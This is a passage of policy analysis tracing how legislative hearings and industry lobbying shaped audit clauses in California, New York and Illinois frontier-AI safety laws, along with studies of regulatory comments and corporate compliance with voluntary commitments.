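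California's law plainly covers models that a large developer uses only internally, but no state body can test such a model or order the developer to contain it. The EU's AI Office can do both for a model on the EU market, but it may have no authority over one the developer has not yet released. California could fix much of its enforcement problem cheaply by letting the Office of Emergency Services send developers written questions after an incident and hire outside specialists to review the answers.

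## Tracing what a forum changed

California passed SB 53 after an expert panel's report, several committee hearings and a summer of private negotiations, so the people behind each can claim some credit for the law. Checking separately what people said in the forum, whether the legal text changed, whether companies then acted differently, and whether harm fell helps in judging such claims. A forum can produce a good discussion and change the legal text without making anyone safer.

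### Evidence for each link

| Link | Evidence that would show it | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| What people said | A dated transcript or letter with a specific proposal, and a search for earlier versions of the same idea | Crediting a witness with something that others had already agreed |
| Whether the text changed | Consecutive drafts compared clause by clause, and a document that names who asked for the change | Assuming that a change came from whoever asked for it most loudly |
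| Whether companies acted differently | Company conduct before and after, compared with companies that the law doesn't cover | Counting what companies already did, or treating a published promise as conduct |
| Whether harm fell | Several years of incident counts, adjusted for how much people use the models and how many incidents come to light | Treating a quiet year as success, or more reports as more harm |

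The error about company conduct is especially easy to make with frontier AI. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow" (quoted in California Legislature, 2025). Suppose that seven of ten covered developers published a safety framework before a law and all ten do so afterwards. At most three of those frameworks could be due to the law, and perhaps fewer if developers it doesn't cover also started publishing that year.

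Harm is the hardest link to check because serious incidents are rare. If there are four a year on average, the chance of seeing two or fewer in a year when nothing has changed is

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 0.24

so a useless law would appear to halve the number of incidents, or do even better, about one year in four. A new reporting duty can create the opposite illusion. If the true number of incidents fell from 20 to 15 while the share that companies reported rose from 30% to 80%, the official count would double from 6 to 12. California's first official summary isn't due until 2027, so nobody can yet test this link for the state laws.

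### The audit clause in California

The audit clause is a good one to trace, because legislators in three states added or deleted it, in most cases at known dates.

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an auditor to check their compliance, and a new state board would have written the auditing standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, reports that Yoshua Bengio was a vocal supporter of the bill and that much of the industry fought it. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings, according to a long extract from his veto message reprinted by the California State Assembly. The extract doesn't mention audits, so the veto reveals little about his view of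 the audit requirement.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no audit clause when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. The committee's staff pointed out that the California working group had recommended independent assessment. They argued that developers shouldn't grade themselves any more than students should, and that requiring audits by law would help a market for auditors grow. The staff proposed that yearly audits begin only in 2030, because critics had said there were too few qualified auditors.

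Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee held its hearing on 16 July and approved the bill 9 to 0, with the new clause, over the objections of technology companies. In the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener accepts the committee's amendments at the start of his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. The credit for the clause belongs to the staff who had read the panel's report, and to whatever they and Wiener had agreed beforehand, though a reader of the Bloomberg Law story could easily conclude that the hearing had produced it.

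The testimony could still have affected what happened next. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, told the committee that "no one understands this technology better than our own developers" and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not improve safety. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin supported the bill that day but urged Wiener to spend the next two months settling his differences with its opponents and making sure the governor could support it.

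On 5 September, a package of 13 amendments removed the audit clause from Wiener's bill. Several of the other amendments also matched what trade groups had requested at the July hearing.

| Request in July | Bill after 5 September |
|---|---|
| Reconsider the audits (CalChamber) | Clause deleted |
| Narrow the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical incidents (CalChamber) | Narrowed |
| Require less detailed disclosure (CalChamber and TechNet, a technology lobby) | Simplified; assessments of internal use go to the state in confidence |
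| Leave out low-risk models that a large developer happens to make (TechNet) | Models below the computation threshold left out of most duties |
| Excuse good-faith mistakes and let companies correct violations (CalChamber) | Some good-faith statements excused; trade groups still complained that there was no right to correct violations |
| Judge models by their risk, not by the developer's size (CalChamber) | Revenue threshold for the main duties raised from $100 million to $500 million |

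The trade groups got most of what they wanted, though on company size the bill moved further from their position. This is good evidence that somebody took their objections seriously, but it doesn't show who got the audit clause deleted. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said at a second hearing on 11 September that the amendments came from negotiations "both with the Governor's admin and stakeholders", according to CalMatters. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so his staff could press for a deletion without explaining it in public. They may have agreed with CalChamber, worried independently about the shortage of auditors, or traded the clause for something else. To find out, a researcher would need the letters and drafts exchanged between the two hearings, and interviews with more than one side.

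Anthropic supported the version without audits and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates", but that doesn't show that Anthropic had asked for the deletion. The trade groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that the deletion weakened OpenAI's complaint that such rules stifle innovation. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

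An analyst at Stanford Law School rated the bill before and after these changes. The *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) gave the August draft a 5 for accountability, partly because of the audits. The follow-up, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), found "only partial or vague alignment" between the enacted law and the same framework. The law became weaker by this measure, but the other 12 amendments also contributed to the drop.

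### A disagreement about New York

In July 2025 the California committee's staff wrote that New York's RAISE Act, which had passed both houses the month before, required independent audits, and cited this as a sign of how important audits might be. At the hearing, Daylami corrected them, saying that the version that passed had no such requirement.

Daylami was probably right, since the staff's footnote links to the bill's "A" print and the legislature passed a later "B" print. If so, a mistake about New York's bill may have helped put the audit clause into California's bill, where it lasted about seven weeks.

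The order of events also affects who gets blamed for the loss of the audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York initially passed the requirement, which disappeared after months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence". If legislators dropped the clause before the June vote, the later bargaining with Governor Hochul can't have removed it. Companies may have lobbied just as hard before the vote, and CSIS reports "fierce opposition" to the clause but doesn't date it. An investigation of influence should therefore compare the dated versions of the bill before asking who lobbied whom.

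The final New York law requires large developers to disclose only how far they involved third-party evaluators, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Supporters of audits have tried again with bills in both houses. The text published by the New York State Senate would require large developers to hire a third party every year to report on whether they follow their own frameworks.

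### Why the clause survived in Illinois

In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315, including its audit clause, as did Secure AI, a safety group that had co-sponsored SB 53. TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The trade groups argued that the state was acting too early because there were no certified auditors and no agreed methods or safety standards for them to use. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that companies had until 2028 to prepare and that checking a developer against its own framework was a modest task.

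Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said that legislators and legal staff had looked into whether anyone could do the work. He said they found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms, and so were "comfortable keeping it in the bill" (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

Senator Curran complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Amendments soon afterwards specified who may do an audit and what it should cover. His remark is unusually easy to connect to a change in the text, but Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency had all made requests that fed into these amendments. Curran identified a real gap, though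 the others might have closed it without him. The amendments also added protection for proprietary information, moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act.

The bill then passed with only five votes against it in the two houses combined. The public sources show which groups asked for amendments but don't match each group to a clause. Anthropic claims that it was the first developer to support the bill and that it negotiated directly with lawmakers, according to *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*. The same article repeats a report that OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm. If that is right, OpenAI may have found audits less threatening than lawsuits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that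 OpenAI also endorsed the states' similar laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

Conditions in Illinois differed from those in California in several ways. Two leading developers supported the audits, a different governor had to sign the bill, and developers already had to publish frameworks in California, so an Illinois audit would add less work than a whole new system. Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 had also renewed concern about frontier AI in Washington. We can't tell from a single success which of these mattered most.

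Dates rule out or weaken some explanations. A longer preparation period can't have been the reason, since California had offered developers until 2030 and Illinois gave them only until 2028. The Hugging Face break-in didn't help pass the clause either, because it began five days after Governor Pritzker signed the bill.

### Studies of public comments

A single clause is a small sample, but *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 US federal consultations on AI by ten agencies. The team started with 13,698 comments, removed very short ones and mass mailings, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

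Tran and colleagues found that a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nine or ten in an equally long comment from a university or civil society group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. These findings count against the idea that companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

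Companies were not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, and 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of the self-citations. But when companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

These results weaken one theory of industry influence, but they don't show that companies lack influence. Tran and colleagues counted sources, so a developer that described its own unpublished tests in detail could appear to offer little evidence. They also didn't count reports attached to comments or study private meetings with officials. They suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, but a count of citations can't establish a motive.

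An official's mention of a comment is also weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, about two-thirds of the time it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups to reject them, which helped the agencies defend their rules in court.

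Ordinary citizens seem to have even less effect. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, which drew 326, 510 and 73 responses. Individuals sent 74% of the American responses but only 36% of those that Australia published, while academics sent more than half of Colombia's. Aaronson and Moreno found no good evidence that any of the three governments had used the responses. A government can use a comment without acknowledging it, so this is stronger evidence of poor feedback than of lack of influence. Poor feedback still gives people little reason to comment again.

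### Studies of whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

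The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, and some of the 16 hardly develop models. The study also has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show whether companies did anything because of them. Wang and colleagues sensibly propose that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, stating what they did for each one and whether they would have done it anyway.

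Researchers have a better chance of measuring change with the newer laws. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. If researchers apply the same criteria again, they can properly compare the frameworks from before and after the law took effect.

The first signs are mixed. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a new document 13 days before the law took effect, although the company already had a safety policy. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The timing suggests that legal deadlines in the EU and the United States had some effect. But the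 institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

There is decent evidence that companies wrote more in response to the laws, but much less evidence that they tested models differently or delayed a release. The Belfer Center's study of outside evaluations points to a similar gap, since it found few documented responses from companies.

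### Whether developers weaken rules or make them workable

Critics of industry involvement say developers water rules down. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains how this can happen even when legislators act in good faith. They know they lack expertise and seek it from large technology companies, which have an interest in the answer. The amendments to SB 53 fit this account well, as does the overall pattern CSIS found, in which the most demanding state bills failed and those close to existing industry practice became law.

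The usual reply is that rules written without developers can't be followed. The White House commitments provide some support for this. Wang and colleagues found many of them too vague to show what a company had to do, and the same security promises applied to companies with very different businesses. In Illinois, requests from Anthropic and others led to clearer rules on who could be an auditor. The shortage of auditors was also a real problem in 2025, and people with no obvious interest in weak rules had raised it too.

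But feasibility can't fully explain what happened in California. The staff had already addressed the complaint about auditors by giving the market more than four years to grow. If that was too short, negotiators could have chosen 2032 or begun with one trial audit, but they deleted the clause. The White House commitments are also hard to reconcile with the feasibility argument, because the companies had agreed to them voluntarily and still produced public evidence for only about half of the indicators.

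Illinois is a difficult case for the critics because its law, the strictest of the three state laws, passed with the support of two of the companies it regulates most directly. Leading developers and their trade associations take opposite sides, so treating "industry" as a single participant is misleading. Developers that already publish detailed frameworks may benefit from a rule that forces their competitors to do the same.

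On the whole, the evidence supports the critics on California's audit clause and the defenders on the details of the Illinois one. When a developer requests a change, a legislator can ask whether it would clarify a duty or only reduce it. If the developer says a duty is impossible to meet, the legislator can ask for wording that would achieve the same aim, such as a later date or a narrower scope. A developer with a real practical problem should be able to suggest an alternative. Daylami offered no alternative to audits in her testimony.

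CSIS also notes that the same few companies, researchers and campaign groups took part in most of these forums, and that legislators in different states coordinated their bills. This makes it harder to settle the argument by comparing more laws, because three similar state laws are not independent evidence. Michigan may provide a slightly better test, because its H.B. 4668 also requires audits but was still far from passage in June 2026. Researchers could record now which groups support the audit requirement, what each wants changed and what the current text requires, before anyone knows the bill's outcome.
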